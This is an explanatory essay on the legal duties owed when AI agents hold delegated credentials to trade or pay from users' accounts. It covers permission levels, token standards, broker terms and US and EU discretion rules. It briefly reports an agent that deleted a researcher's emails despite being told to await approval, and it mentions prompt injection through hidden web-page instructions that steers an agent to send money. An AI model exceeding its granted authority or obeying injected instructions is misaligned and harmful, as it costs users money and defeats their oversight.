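# How Delegated Credentials Change the Duties Owed by AI Agents Acting for Users

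## From recommending to executing: the kinds of access a user can hand over

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions for a user. To act in the user's bank, brokerage or shopping account, it needs a delegated credential, which is anything the user hands over so that another can act there, such as a password, an access token or a power of attorney. The credential lets the software place an order or move money itself, rather than only recommend that the user do so. US law has not settled what the companies behind the software owe the user once that happens. Under one view, the user is responsible for the agent as for any other tool. Under other views, the companies' duties begin when the software decides for the user, when it gains access to the account, or as early as the first recommendation, or they depend on the authority the user granted.

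*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) explains that an agent runs on the same kind of language model as a chatbot. A chatbot returns text and waits for the next prompt, while an agent calls outside tools and works through a task in many steps. Some agents pause for approval before each action, and others run a whole workflow unsupervised. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) argues that bad output can do less harm when a person still has to interpret it and act on it. An agent that executes on its own removes that check.

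Ordinary investors can already use agents that execute trades. According to Miczulski's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?*, the broker Public began rolling out its version on March 31, 2026, Robinhood launched agentic trading on May 27, the crypto exchange Coinbase followed on June 11, and SoFi launched Composer in late June. Public asks the customer to approve an agent before it goes live, while Coinbase relies on limits the user sets on trade size and spending.

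### Who can owe a duty

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of US common law that courts often follow, defines an agent as a person who acts on behalf of another person, the principal, and under the principal's control, with the consent of both. The relationship is fiduciary, so the legal agent must act loyally in the principal's interest.

An AI agent does not fit this definition. Software cannot consent, and the Restatement gives the power to act for another to a "person". One of its official comments, quoted in *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them." Kolt reports an apparent consensus on the point but adds two cautions. The comment qualifies its description with "at present", which leaves room for a different rule later, and it leaves out the view of earlier scholars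 who thought that a computer doing a human agent's job should be treated like one.

Riedl and Desai imagine a human agent who may spend up to $100 on a delivery but spends $150. If the extra spending went beyond the agent's authority, the agent owes the $50 difference. Software has no money, so the user, one of the companies involved or the seller has to cover the $50.

Companies have tried to shift responsibility onto their software. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes how an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer in 2022 that a discount was available. The airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A civil tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument in 2024. The decision shows that a tribunal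 may give little weight to the idea that software is itself responsible, but it does not bind US courts. It also concerned a company's own chatbot, so it leaves open who is responsible for software that acts for the customer.

Any "duty of the AI agent" is therefore a duty of some person or company. Apart from the user, this could be the provider, which supplies the agent, or the account provider, which is the bank, broker, retirement-plan custodian or shop where the user has the account. The provider may be two companies, a developer that trained the underlying model and a deployer that built a product from it.

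The duties at issue have counterparts in the Restatement's rules for human agents, which Desai and Riedl summarize:

- Care: acting with the competence and diligence normal for the task.
- Loyalty: putting the user's interests ahead of one's own.
- Staying within authority: doing only what the user has allowed, expressly or by reasonable implication.
- Informing: passing on what one learns that bears on the user's affairs.
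- Safeguarding: keeping the user's assets separate and not exploiting confidential data.
- Keeping records: being able to account afterwards for every transaction.

### What Dana can hand over

Dana, a hypothetical user, has $20,000 in a brokerage account and $180,000 in a workplace retirement plan. Dana tells an AI agent to keep a 60/40 mix of stocks and bonds and to cut fees.

That instruction doesn't say whether the 60/40 mix applies to the whole $200,000 or to each account separately. If it applies to the whole, Dana needs $120,000 in stocks and $80,000 in bonds, and the agent could hold all the bonds in the retirement plan. If it applies to each account, the brokerage account needs $8,000 in bonds. Dana also hasn't said whether a lower fee is worth the tax on selling a fund at a profit. An agent that only recommends can ask Dana these questions, but one that executes may settle them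 itself by trading.

The crudest credential is a shared password. Dana types the username and password for the retirement plan into the agent's software, which stores them and logs in through the same page Dana uses. The agent can then do whatever Dana can there, including switching funds and requesting a withdrawal. Dana may tell it only to look, but the custodian's system doesn't enforce that instruction. To end the access, Dana has to change the password.

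A revocable token gives the agent narrower access than a password does. Under OAuth, the usual standard for such tokens, the agent's software sends Dana to the broker's own login page. Dana logs in, sees which permissions, or "scopes", the software wants, and approves them. The broker's authorization server then issues an access token, a string of characters that the software attaches to its later requests. The agent never sees the password, and the broker can refuse any request outside the approved scopes. Tokens can expire, and the broker can cancel one without changing Dana's password. But many are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, including a thief.

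Agents commonly use such tokens through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic launched in November 2024 as an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. A broker that supports MCP runs a server with tools that the agent's software calls by name, such as one that reads a balance and another that places an order. Under the authorization rules in Model Context Protocol (2025), the software is to request only the permissions it needs and send its token with every request. The server must check that the token is meant only for that server. If an agent with read-only permission tries to place an order, the server should refuse and list the missing permission. The software can then seek a broader token, normally by sending Dana back to the approval page.

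The current version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) dates from July 28, 2026. Each request identifies the software that sends it, and a server can ask for a missing detail or a confirmation before acting on a call (Model Context Protocol, 2026). However, Dana's answer passes through the agent's own software, so the broker doesn't receive the approval directly from Dana. Developers download the main MCP software kits close to half a billion times a month, but the standard still treats authorization as optional. Genasci Smith and colleagues attribute uneven protection to that choice.

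A user can also limit losses by funding a separate account for the agent. Dana could open a second brokerage account, move $5,000 into it and issue a token that allows trading only there. The balance then caps the loss, whatever the agent does. The agent may still be able to read accounts it cannot trade in. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, for instance, a connected agent can read all of a customer's accounts but trade only in the dedicated one.

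The oldest form is the power of attorney, a signed document in which one person authorizes another to act. It may cover trading alone or extend to withdrawals. Because only a person can be a legal agent, Dana would have to name a human or a company, which might then run the AI agent. Instead of cancelling a token, Dana would withdraw the authority by notifying the holder, under the American Law Institute's rules. A broker that has not heard about this may still reasonably believe that the authority stands, so Dana needs to tell the broker as well.

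### Impersonation and delegation

An account provider that receives a valid token may still not know who is using it. *RFC 8693*, the internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues for exchanging one OAuth token for another, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, the acting party receives the user's rights within some defined context and is "indistinguishable" from the user there. Under delegation, the acting party keeps its own identity, and the account provider can see that it is acting for the user. The standard's example is one server calling another on a user's behalf, but the distinction also applies to AI agents.

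The exchange begins when the agent's software sends the authorization server a subject token, which stands for Dana. The software may also send an actor token, which stands for the agent. The server checks the tokens and decides what to issue under its own policy. A delegation token typically names both parties, with Dana as the subject and the agent in a separate actor field. If one agent hands part of the job to another, that field can record the chain of delegation.

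If Dana's agent sells part of a stock fund by impersonating Dana, the broker's log shows a sale by Dana. Under delegation, the log shows that a named agent made the sale for Dana, which matters a great deal if Dana later disputes the trade.

An impersonation token can still be narrow in scope, short-lived or good for a single use. But the agent looks like Dana to the broker, so the broker cannot apply different rules to them, such as barring agents from making withdrawals while letting Dana make them. Delegation makes such rules possible and also lets the broker cut off one faulty agent while leaving Dana's own login working. A shared password amounts to impersonation with no limits, and a broker that grows suspicious can do little except lock out Dana along with the agent.

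The broker also cannot rely on other means to spot the software. According to *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026), current identity systems cannot verifiably tell AI agents from humans.

Even with tokens, revoking access may not take effect immediately. Jones and colleagues point out that the exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. If Dana cancels the original, the agent's token may keep working until it expires, unless the systems pass the cancellation along. The obvious remedy is to give tokens short lifetimes, and the token in one of the standard's examples lasts a minute.

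### Five levels of permission

How much an agent can do with its access does not depend on whose name it acts under. The scale below runs from advice to full control.

| Level | What the agent can do | A credential that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Read the accounts and recommend | Read-only token |
| 1 | Prepare an order for Dana to approve | Token that can draft orders but not submit them |
| 2 | Execute within set limits | Token with caps on amounts, funds or time |
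| 3 | Decide freely in a separate, capped account | Trading token for that account alone |
| 4 | Use everything, including withdrawals | Shared password, or a full power of attorney held by a person or company |

Suppose Dana starts with the right mix, and stocks then rise 10 percent while bonds stay flat. The $120,000 in stocks becomes $132,000, the total becomes $212,000, and the share in stocks rises to just over 62 percent. Getting back to 60 percent means moving $4,800 from stocks into bonds.

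At level 0 the agent works out that figure and tells Dana. It may also point out that a fund in the retirement plan charges 0.6 percent a year when a similar one charges 0.1 percent, a difference of $900 a year on $180,000. Dana can follow the advice or ignore it. The agent cannot lose Dana's money directly, though bad advice can lead Dana to lose it. The agent also already has a full picture of Dana's finances, which could leak.

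At level 1, the agent prepares the order and shows it on Dana's screen for approval. If the agent has entered $48,000 instead of $4,800, Dana can catch the error, but only by reading the order before approving it.

Level 2 removes that pause for some trades. Dana might allow sales of up to $2,000 a month, with the proceeds going into any of three named funds. The agent could then finish the $4,800 move in three months without asking. It could not buy anything else, but it could still trade badly within the limits. Over a year, it could sell up to $24,000 of investments without Dana reviewing any of the sales, which is more than the brokerage account held at the start.

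At level 3 the agent has broad discretion, meaning it can decide on a transaction without the user's specific approval. It could put the $5,000 in the separate account into a single stock and lose all of it, but Dana could lose no more than that as long as the account cannot borrow. The cap also limits the useful work the agent can do. If the $5,000 were in stocks, the agent could just about correct this year's drift, but it could do nothing about the expensive fund in the retirement plan, where the savings are.

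Level 4 lets the agent do the whole job in both accounts at once. It also lets the agent sell everything, send the proceeds to someone else's bank account, or withdraw from the retirement plan and leave Dana with a tax bill on top of the loss. Anyone who takes control of the agent, perhaps by planting hidden instructions in a web page it reads, can do the same.

A credential can allow a higher level of access than Dana asks for. If the retirement plan's custodian offers no tokens, Dana may share the password and tell the agent only to make recommendations. The agent then has level 4 access under a level 0 instruction. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, an executive of FINRA, which oversees US brokers, lists among the risks of AI agents that they may act beyond the scope and authority the user intended. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe a February 2026 case in which an AI security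 researcher at Meta told an agent built on the open-source program OpenClaw to recommend emails for deletion and wait for approval. The researcher reported that it deleted emails anyway. The instruction was at level 1, but the agent's access to the inbox included the power to delete.

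## The view that the agent is a tool and the user answers for it

Companies that let AI agents into customers' accounts generally hold the user responsible for whatever the agent does there. According to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026), Robinhood holds that hosting an agent is not financial advice. The broker compares what the agent suggests or does to what a customer might get by asking the internet or a friend.

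People who hold this view point to the user's control over the agent. Dana picks the agent, writes its instructions, decides how much money it can reach and can disconnect it. Only Dana knows whether losing $5,000 would be a nuisance or a disaster. And if someone else, such as the broker, had to cover the agent's losses, Dana could tell it to gamble, then keep any winnings.

The broker's role also looks unchanged. If Dana types an order to put $5,000 into a single stock, a self-directed broker fills it without asking whether it is wise, because US rules on suitable investments generally apply to what a broker recommends. Having Dana's agent place the same order doesn't change how wise it is. Customers already bear the results of automatic instructions such as stop-loss orders, which sell a stock once its price falls to a set level, even if the customer is asleep.

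A broker that had to judge every agent's strategy would also have to pay for people or software to do it, and would probably recover the cost through fees or minimum balances. These would affect small investors first. Robinhood's agentic account currently has no minimum deposit, according to Finder, a comparison site that earns money from some of the companies it covers.

### Robinhood's Agentic Trading

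Robinhood first built Agentic Trading for customers who bring their own agent. If Dana uses Claude, Dana adds Robinhood's MCP link to Claude and logs in to Robinhood on a desktop computer to authorize the connection. Robinhood prompts Dana to open a separate "Agentic" account, and Dana moves money into it. The account has to be an ordinary individual account, so Dana could not use Agentic Trading for retirement savings.

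The agent then works by calling Robinhood's tools. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists ten, including one that looks up prices, one that simulates an order and returns warnings, and one that places the order. At launch, the agent could only buy stocks and sell the ones it held. Robinhood has since added options and crypto, though Finder notes that agents cannot transfer crypto out of the account.

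Robinhood says the agent can read account numbers, balances, positions, order history and watchlists in the customer's other accounts. Once the data reach the company that runs the AI model, that company's terms apply instead of Robinhood's.

Dana can review each order before the agent places it or tell the agent to trade without asking. Finder reports that Robinhood is still rolling out its approval setting for outside agents. Customers who don't have it yet must rely on the agent to follow an instruction to ask first. Robinhood also sends a notification after every trade, shows a live feed of the agent's activity and lets the customer disconnect the agent with one tap.

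Robinhood's terms treat the agent's choices as the customer's. Robinhood tells customers that "all investment decisions are yours," including when an agent places the order. The customer assumes all the risk and must monitor the account and make sure the agent is working as intended. In its launch statement, Robinhood (2026) added that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the outside agents. It promised that if a trade looks wrong, support staff can compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did and help resolve the dispute, but it did not promise to pay for the mistake.

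In September, Robinhood (2026) announced Robinhood Agents, a version for people who don't have their own agent. The customer names an agent in the app, picks a model from a menu and sets limits. The customer must approve each trade unless they turn that requirement off. *Put institutional power to work*, the product page, repeats Robinhood's statement that it does not control or supervise the agents.

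That statement fits the in-app version less well, because Robinhood selects the models on the menu, connects them to the account and chooses the default settings. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, a pre-release contract for employees who tested the in-app agent, acknowledges that the company operates the platform around the model. It still makes the tester responsible for the strategy and for every trade, including trades placed while the approval setting is not working. The customer terms may differ.

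So far, most customers seem to be risking little. The Information reported in July that they were largely experimenting and that some used their agents mainly for research. According to Robinhood's second-quarter results, which Mondo Visione published, nearly 100,000 customers had over $100 million in agentic accounts, or roughly $1,000 each. Finder gives a later figure of about 200,000 customers.

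Robinhood's rivals divide responsibility in much the same way. Webull also lets customers connect an outside agent, and it offers a mode that lets the agent do research but not trade. Public and SoFi build the AI into their own apps, though Roberts reports that Public, like Coinbase, also accepts outside agents through MCP. SoFi's Composer comes closest to an ordinary tool, since it carries out rules the customer has already reviewed and tested.

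According to Miczulski, the terms at Webull, Public and SoFi all leave losses with the user. Public's customers must decide for themselves whether a strategy suits them. Webull provides its tools "as is" and makes the customer solely responsible for checking the details of every order before it executes, which a customer who lets an agent trade overnight can hardly do.

### Contracts made by software

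The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, also supports this view. Under section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no human knew about it or looked at its terms. The Act defines an electronic agent as any program that can start or respond to a transaction without a human reviewing each step, which is broad enough to include an AI agent. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, consider it well settled that AI agents can form contracts for their users.

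Suppose Dana's agent subscribes to a market-data service for $30 a month. Dana can't get out of the contract merely because no human reviewed the order, but the seller has to show that the order was Dana's. Under section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. The seller can prove this in any way, including by showing that a security procedure, such as a login, worked properly.

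The official comment on section 9 gives the example of a business that programs its computer to order goods when inventory data meet certain conditions. The resulting purchase order is attributed to the business. Dana's case is harder because Dana asked the agent to cut fees, and nobody programmed it to buy a subscription. Section 9 makes Dana answerable for Dana's own acts, but it doesn't settle when an unforeseen act by software counts as one of them. A valid login shows that Dana gave the agent access, but it is weaker evidence that Dana wanted the subscription.

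Even if the contract binds Dana, it determines only what Dana and the seller owe each other. Stern and Greenwood point out that the company operating the software may also be the customer's legal agent, depending on the terms and on how the customer set up the software. In that case, Dana might owe the seller $30 a month and have a claim against the company for the same amount.

### A mistaken $900 payment

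Regulation E, the main federal rule for payments from a bank account, limits what consumers can lose to "unauthorized" transfers. Under 12 CFR 1005.2(m), which BankersOnline's *Part 1005* reproduces, a transfer is unauthorized if a person other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit. But if the consumer "furnished the access device" to that person, the person's transfers do not count as unauthorized until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer make them.

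Suppose Dana gives the agent the password to a checking account and asks it to pay a roofer $900. The agent instead sends the money to a stranger with a similar name on the list of payees. Dana gets no benefit, since the roofer is still unpaid. Dana also did not authorize a payment to the stranger, although a bank might argue that a reasonable mistake falls within an agent's actual authority.

The bank doesn't need that argument, because Dana handed over the password. *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the regulation, lists debit cards, PINs and other means that a consumer may use to initiate a transfer as access devices. A password fits that description. The bank can therefore refuse to treat the payment as unauthorized, and Dana loses $900 unless the stranger or the provider repays it.

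Suppose the agent makes the mistake on Monday, Dana notifies the bank on Tuesday, and the agent repeats the mistake on Wednesday. Dana bears Monday's $900, but Wednesday's payment should count as unauthorized. Under the rule, the notice has to reach the bank, so telling the agent to stop or complaining to the company that supplies it is not enough.

Dana would be better protected against a thief. If a scammer tricks Dana into revealing the password, Dana has not "furnished" it under the official interpretation, although the plain wording might suggest otherwise, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) explains. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* likewise state that a consumer who hands over account information because of fraud has not furnished an access device. If a thief steals Dana's debit card and takes $900, Dana generally owes no more than $50, provided Dana reports the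 theft within two business days of discovering it, whereas the agent's mistake costs Dana the full $900.

All of this assumes that a "person" made the payment. The regulation's text on Lexaris, a legal database, defines a person as a natural person or an organization, and software is neither. The GPO (2014) edition of an older version defines an unauthorized transfer in the same words, so the drafters did not have AI agents in mind.

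A bank could argue that the agent is Dana's instrument, so Dana made the payment. Or it could argue that the provider is the person, because the provider's systems hold the password and send the payment. Dana bears Monday's loss either way. If the provider is the person, Dana's notice to the bank restores the protection for Wednesday's payment, but if the agent is only an instrument, the bank might say that Dana made that payment too. And if Dana runs an open-source agent on a home computer, there may be no provider holding the password.

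Tokens make the rule even harder to apply. An access device is something the consumer may use to initiate a transfer, but Dana never sees or uses the agent's token. If the token isn't an access device, the furnished-access exception may not apply, and the bank might have to bear the loss.

It is also unclear what happens if a criminal hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them and sends the criminal $900. Dana gave the password to the agent's provider, not to the criminal, which favors Dana. But the CFPB's answer about fraud concerns a consumer who is deceived into sharing access. Dana shared it willingly, and the deception came later and targeted the software.

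Regulation E does not cover securities trades through a regulated broker, so it would not help Dana recover money lost on a bad stock purchase. Credit cards fall under separate rules. Robinhood's *Agentic Credit Card* describes a virtual card for agents with two optional settings, a monthly limit and approval of each purchase. When the card launched, American Banker's *Robinhood's bet on agentic trading and purchasing is 'wake-up call'* reported that the terms make users responsible for what their agents buy. The magazine asked the issuing bank and Visa how they would handle a disputed charge if an agent misunderstood its user, but neither responded.

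### Who could have prevented the loss

The tool view is most convincing when the user has chosen how much to risk. If Dana puts $1,000 into a separate account and tells an agent to trade freely, she has a weak claim to be repaid when the trades go badly. Losses can be much larger when an agent can send money out of an account. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) reports that an AI trading bot sent $250,000 instead of a small tip.

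Even when it is fair for the user to bear the loss, the view sets no standard for the provider. Suppose two companies offer agents that can pay Dana's roofer. One company's software checks the payee's name and account number against the roofer's invoice and stops if they don't match. The other company skips this check to save money. If its agent pays the wrong person, Dana bears the $900 loss, and the company loses nothing for skipping the check. Dana probably couldn't have known about this difference when choosing between the companies.

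People who make tools have duties too, so calling the agent a tool does not remove this problem. The owner of a power saw is responsible for cutting carefully, but the manufacturer can still be liable if the blade guard is defective. If an AI agent is like a saw, its provider should at least have to build it with reasonable care.

Brokers that only execute orders also have more duties than the argument from their traditional role suggests. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers with direct market access to maintain controls that block apparently erroneous orders. A broker can therefore have a duty to stop an order for 10,000 shares that should have been for 100, even though it has no duty to ask whether the stock is a good investment. For AI agents, FINRA recommends that brokers build in safeguards, track what the agents do and work out where humans need to oversee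 them, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*. That advice is hard to reconcile with a broker's statement that it does not monitor the agents.

The difficulty of supervising agents also weakens the argument from control. Robinhood warns that AI-driven strategies can move quickly and be hard to monitor or stop in real time. It reported that by late September over 150,000 customers had agentic accounts and agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day, or a little under 200 times per customer. Many of these uses are probably price checks, but a customer who wants to know why an agent made a trade may have to look through them. Disconnecting the agent prevents further trades but does not reverse those it has already made.

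Robinhood has some reason to want safe agents, since customers who lose money may leave. But it can earn as much from a trade Dana never wanted as from one Dana intended. The Information explains that the company charges no commission on stock trades and is instead paid by the trading firms it sends orders to.

There is also a limit to the responsibility a user can take on. Lawyers from the firm Husch Blackwell, writing on LexBlog, read Robinhood's terms as suggesting that the user is responsible even for an agent's violations of the law. But some violations depend on intent. Spoofing, for example, means placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone fills it. If Dana's agent adopts this tactic on its own, Dana placed the orders under the terms but never intended to cancel them. The lawyers conclude that it is unclear who, if anyone, had the required intent.

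The cost depends on the duty. Checking a payee's name costs little, while having a human adviser review every trade would be expensive. Robinhood's business suggests that ordinary investors can afford some protection. The company also runs an automated investing service through an SEC-registered adviser, which owes its clients a fiduciary duty. The Information reports that the service charges a small percentage fee and had attracted more than 285,000 customers by late April, about a year after it began. But Robinhood manages those customers' portfolios, and they cannot have an agent carry out strategies of their own. A duty to judge whatever strategy a customer invents could cost much more.

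## The view that duties begin when the agent decides for the user

Financial regulators already require a firm that chooses Dana's trades to look after the account continuously, while a broker that only fills Dana's orders owes a short list of duties, most of which end with each trade. The same approach to AI agents would place the heavier duties on a company once its software has discretion to trade without Dana's approval. Companies would owe less at levels 0 and 1, and a broker would not have to judge every strategy a customer invents.

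The argument for starting duties when the agent decides for the user is that Dana can turn down a bad recommendation but not a trade that has already gone through. Regulators broadly agree on that, but they define discretion differently, and the differences become clear with an instruction as loose as "keep a 60/40 mix and cut fees."

### Discretion in US securities law

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 regulates people who advise others about securities for pay. Brokers are exempt if their advice is "solely incidental" to their business of carrying out trades and they receive no special compensation for it. Congress included the exemption because brokers then routinely advised customers as part of their service. The SEC explained in its interpretation IA-5249 (Federal Register, 2019) when a broker that makes decisions for customers loses the exemption.

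A broker loses its exclusion from the Investment Advisers Act by taking unlimited discretion, which the SEC describes as the "ability or authority" to trade for a customer "without consulting the customer". Temporary or limited discretion does not have this effect. The SEC's seven examples include choosing the price or time for an order when the customer has named the security and the amount, and trading occasionally while a customer is unavailable. A broker may also move cash between money market funds, or sell securities to meet a customer's obligations, such as a margin call. It may replace a losing bond with a similar one so the customer can claim a tax loss, or buy a bond with a credit rating and maturity that the customer specified.

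In the remaining example, which is the most relevant to AI agents, a broker may trade a security, or a type of security, "limited by specific parameters established by the customer." The SEC does not say how specific the parameters must be. It considers all the circumstances to decide whether the broker's authority is so "comprehensive and continuous" that the relationship is mainly advisory. An earlier version of the list let brokers trade for an absent customer for up to a few months, but the SEC dropped that wording in 2019 because discretion lasting that long may indicate an advisory relationship. An agent's authority to maintain Dana's 60/40 mix has no end date.

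A broker's terms may not settle who made a decision. The SEC also relies on the definition of "investment discretion" in the Securities Exchange Act, which covers a person who makes the decisions "even though some other person may have responsibility" for them. Robinhood's terms treat every investment decision as the customer's. If a broker's own software picked the stock, the broker might still meet the definition despite such terms. Whether a company can use its terms to waive an adviser's duties is a separate question.

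A broker could also lose the exemption by running an agent, even if the agent has no power to trade. Under the SEC's interpretation, a broker may agree, for example, to review an account every quarter and recommend changes, but it may not agree to monitor the account continuously, which is one of the main things an AI agent offers. If Dana's broker supplied an agent that watched her account all day, the broker might have to register as an adviser even though Dana approved every order. Charging separately for the agent could have the same result, since a clearly identifiable fee for advice counts as special compensation.

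FINRA's *3260. Discretionary Accounts* bars brokerage firms and their representatives from using "any discretionary power" in a customer's account without the customer's prior written authorization, which must name the individual who will use it. The firm must also accept the account in writing, promptly approve each discretionary order in writing, and review the account often enough to catch excessive trading. The main exception applies when a customer orders a definite amount of a specified security and lets the broker choose the price or time. That permission lasts only until the end of the business day, unless the customer signs a different instruction.

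FINRA has enforced this rule against a broker who did roughly what Dana wants an agent to do. Lofchie's *FINRA Sanctions Broker for Trading and Recordkeeping Violations* describes a broker who discussed general strategies with customers, then made more than 250 trades in two accounts without discussing each one with them at the time. The customers had not given written authorization, and the firm had not approved the arrangement. FINRA suspended the broker for 45 days and imposed a $10,000 fine, though the penalty also covered business text messages sent from a personal phone. Lofchie notes that nothing indicates the customers lost money.

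"Keep a 60/40 mix and cut fees" is a general strategy too. If Dana gave that instruction to a human broker over the phone, the broker would break Rule 3260 with the first trade. But the rule covers only brokerage firms and the people who work for them. When Dana connects an outside agent, neither the firm nor its staff is choosing the trades, so the rule probably doesn't apply.

The rule is hard to apply when the broker itself supplies the agent. Software is not an "individual" whom Dana could name in the authorization. A broker with 150,000 customers whose agents each made one trade a day would also have to approve 150,000 orders daily, and it would be tempted to have more software approve them.

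### Discretion in futures trading

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, defines discretion more simply. According to eCFR's *§ 4.10 Definitions*, a person "directs" a client's account if the client has authorized that person to have trades made "without the client's specific authorization". The phrase "specific authorization" might seem as open to argument as "specific parameters" is in securities law.

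A separate rule for futures brokers leaves less room. Under eCFR's *§ 166.2 Authorization to trade*, a customer has specifically authorized a trade only after specifying "the precise commodity interest" and "the exact amount" to buy or sell. Otherwise, the broker needs the customer's general authority in writing. If Dana asks for two contracts of a named Treasury future, her request is specific even if the broker picks the time and price, but if she asks for "more exposure to bonds", the broker needs that written authority.

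Whether a company directs a client's account also affects whether it has to register. People who are paid to advise others on futures trading generally have to register with the CFTC, but its staff describe an exemption for those who neither direct client accounts nor tailor their advice to particular clients. A company whose agent trades futures for Dana on its own could not use that exemption. A company whose agent only gives advice could not use it either if the advice takes account of what Dana owns.

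### Automatic trades in the EU and the UK

EU law calls discretionary trading "portfolio management", and a firm needs authorization to offer it. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national regulators, has had to decide whether the term covers services in which a computer places the trades. ESMA's *MiFID Questions and Answers* (2015) includes a 2012 answer about a website whose clients choose an outside trader to follow. The website automatically turns each of the trader's buy and sell signals into an order for the client.

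ESMA concluded that the website was managing portfolios because, after the initial agreement, the investment decisions took effect "without any intervention being necessary by the client". A client who limited how much to invest or lose was still receiving portfolio management. The answer would be different if the client had to confirm each trade, or if the client set the exact trigger for each one, for example by choosing to buy instrument A when its price on market B reached level C.

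ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on supervisory expectations in relation to firms offering copy trading* (2023) applies this reasoning to services that let customers copy other investors' trades. Some of these services give the customer a limited time to change or cancel a trade before it goes through, but ESMA still treats this as portfolio management because the trade happens if the customer does nothing. Approving trades in bulk beforehand, which ESMA likens to "a blank check", does not count as approving each one. Clicking an "autocopy" button can be enough to give the firm a mandate. By the same logic, a user who turns off an agent's approval setting may be giving the agent a mandate.

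The briefing does not bind national regulators, but ESMA kept to its approach in *Autotrading* (2025), which extends the same classification to services that trade crypto-assets. According to the trade publication LeapRate, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority likewise regards copy trading as similar to portfolio management only when trades execute without manual input from the account holder. That position concerned customers who copy other people's trades, not customers with AI agents.

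ESMA also says that if one firm collects the signals and sends orders automatically, and a second firm carries them out, the first is managing the portfolio and the second is only executing orders. An outside agent connected to Dana's broker would look much like this, with the agent's provider as the first firm. If a single firm does both jobs and has direct links to the traders whose decisions it copies, ESMA thinks it "highly unlikely" that the firm is only executing orders. A broker with its own in-app agent would have trouble arguing that it only executes orders.

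### Dana's instruction under each test

Suppose Dana again needs to move $4,800 from a stock fund to a bond fund. The table shows five ways Dana could leave the job to an agent, assuming the rules cover the company running the agent. In the CFTC column, Dana gives the same kind of instruction for futures.

| What Dana does | SEC | FINRA | CFTC | ESMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each order | No discretion | No discretion | Specific authorization | Not portfolio management |
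| Names the funds and the amount, and lets the agent pick the moment that day | Limited discretion | Exempt until the end of the day | Specific authorization | Probably not portfolio management |
| Has ten minutes to cancel each order the agent proposes | Unclear | Probably needs written authorization | Needs written authorization | Portfolio management |
| Allows sales of up to $2,000 a month, with the proceeds going into three named funds | Probably limited discretion | Needs written authorization | Needs written authorization | Portfolio management |
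| Says only "keep a 60/40 mix and cut fees" | Probably unlimited discretion | Needs written authorization | Needs written authorization | Portfolio management |

The results differ most for the $2,000 monthly allowance, which is level 2 on the permission scale. Dana has named the funds the agent can buy and capped the amount, so a US broker could argue that the agent is trading within "specific parameters" and that the broker need not register as an adviser. In the EU, the same arrangement would be portfolio management because, despite the spending limit, the agent still decides when to sell, how much to sell and which of the three funds to buy. FINRA and the CFTC would allow a broker to trade this way once Dana had agreed in writing.

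The 60 and 40 fix only the proportions, and many combinations of funds would satisfy them, though a broker might say that they are specific parameters too. Asking the agent to cut fees also gives it a reason to replace almost anything Dana owns. With no end date, the authority looks comprehensive and continuous, which is how the SEC describes unlimited discretion.

Dana could get a different result by being more precise. Suppose Dana told the agent to wait until stocks exceeded 62 percent of the total, then sell enough of Fund A to bring them back to 60 percent and put the proceeds in Fund B. Anyone who knew the prices could work out the order. ESMA would probably treat the decision as Dana's, since Dana set the trigger and left nothing to choose. A futures broker given an equivalent instruction might still want written authority, because Dana would have supplied a formula instead of an exact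 amount.

### What a company owes once it has discretion

A Michigan case about an accountant who lost an inheritance offers the clearest comparison of a broker's duties with and without discretion. Sheldon Leib opened a margin account, which let him trade with borrowed money, at Merrill Lynch in December 1971. He deposited $30,000, gave his objectives as growth and speculation, and traded heavily on his broker's suggestions. By April 1973, he had bought $298,507 of securities and paid about $10,100 in commissions and interest, and he had almost nothing left. He sued, arguing that the broker should have told him trading this way could not make money.

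Judge Feikens (1978), in *Leib v. Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith*, ruled against him. Nearly all the stocks had been the broker's idea, but Leib understood the market, spoke to the broker four or five times a day and approved every trade. The account was therefore non-discretionary, and the broker owed him only these duties:

- Study a stock before recommending it.
- Carry out orders promptly and in the way that best serves the customer.
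- Explain the risks of buying or selling a particular security.
- Avoid self-dealing, and disclose any personal interest in a recommended stock.
- Do not misrepresent any important fact about the trade.
- Trade only with the customer's prior authorization.

These duties apply to one transaction at a time and end when it closes. The broker did not have to warn Leib that his overall pattern of trading was almost too risky to be profitable, or point out how the commissions he paid compared with what he was making.

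A broker with discretion does not need permission for each trade but takes on broader duties, which Feikens lists as follows:

- Manage the account according to the customer's needs and objectives.
- Keep up with changes in the market and act to protect the customer.
- Tell the customer about each completed trade.
- Explain the practical effects and risks of the way the broker is trading.

Courts have also imposed these duties on brokers who took control of an account that was non-discretionary on paper. This matters for users who approve whatever an agent proposes.

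The distinction has lasted. In *Kwiatkowski*, a federal appeals court held that a broker who gives advice on a non-discretionary account has no continuing duty to update that advice, even if the facts change. The law firm Paul Weiss (2002) describes the exceptions as narrow, such as when a client is vulnerable and the broker has effectively taken over the account.

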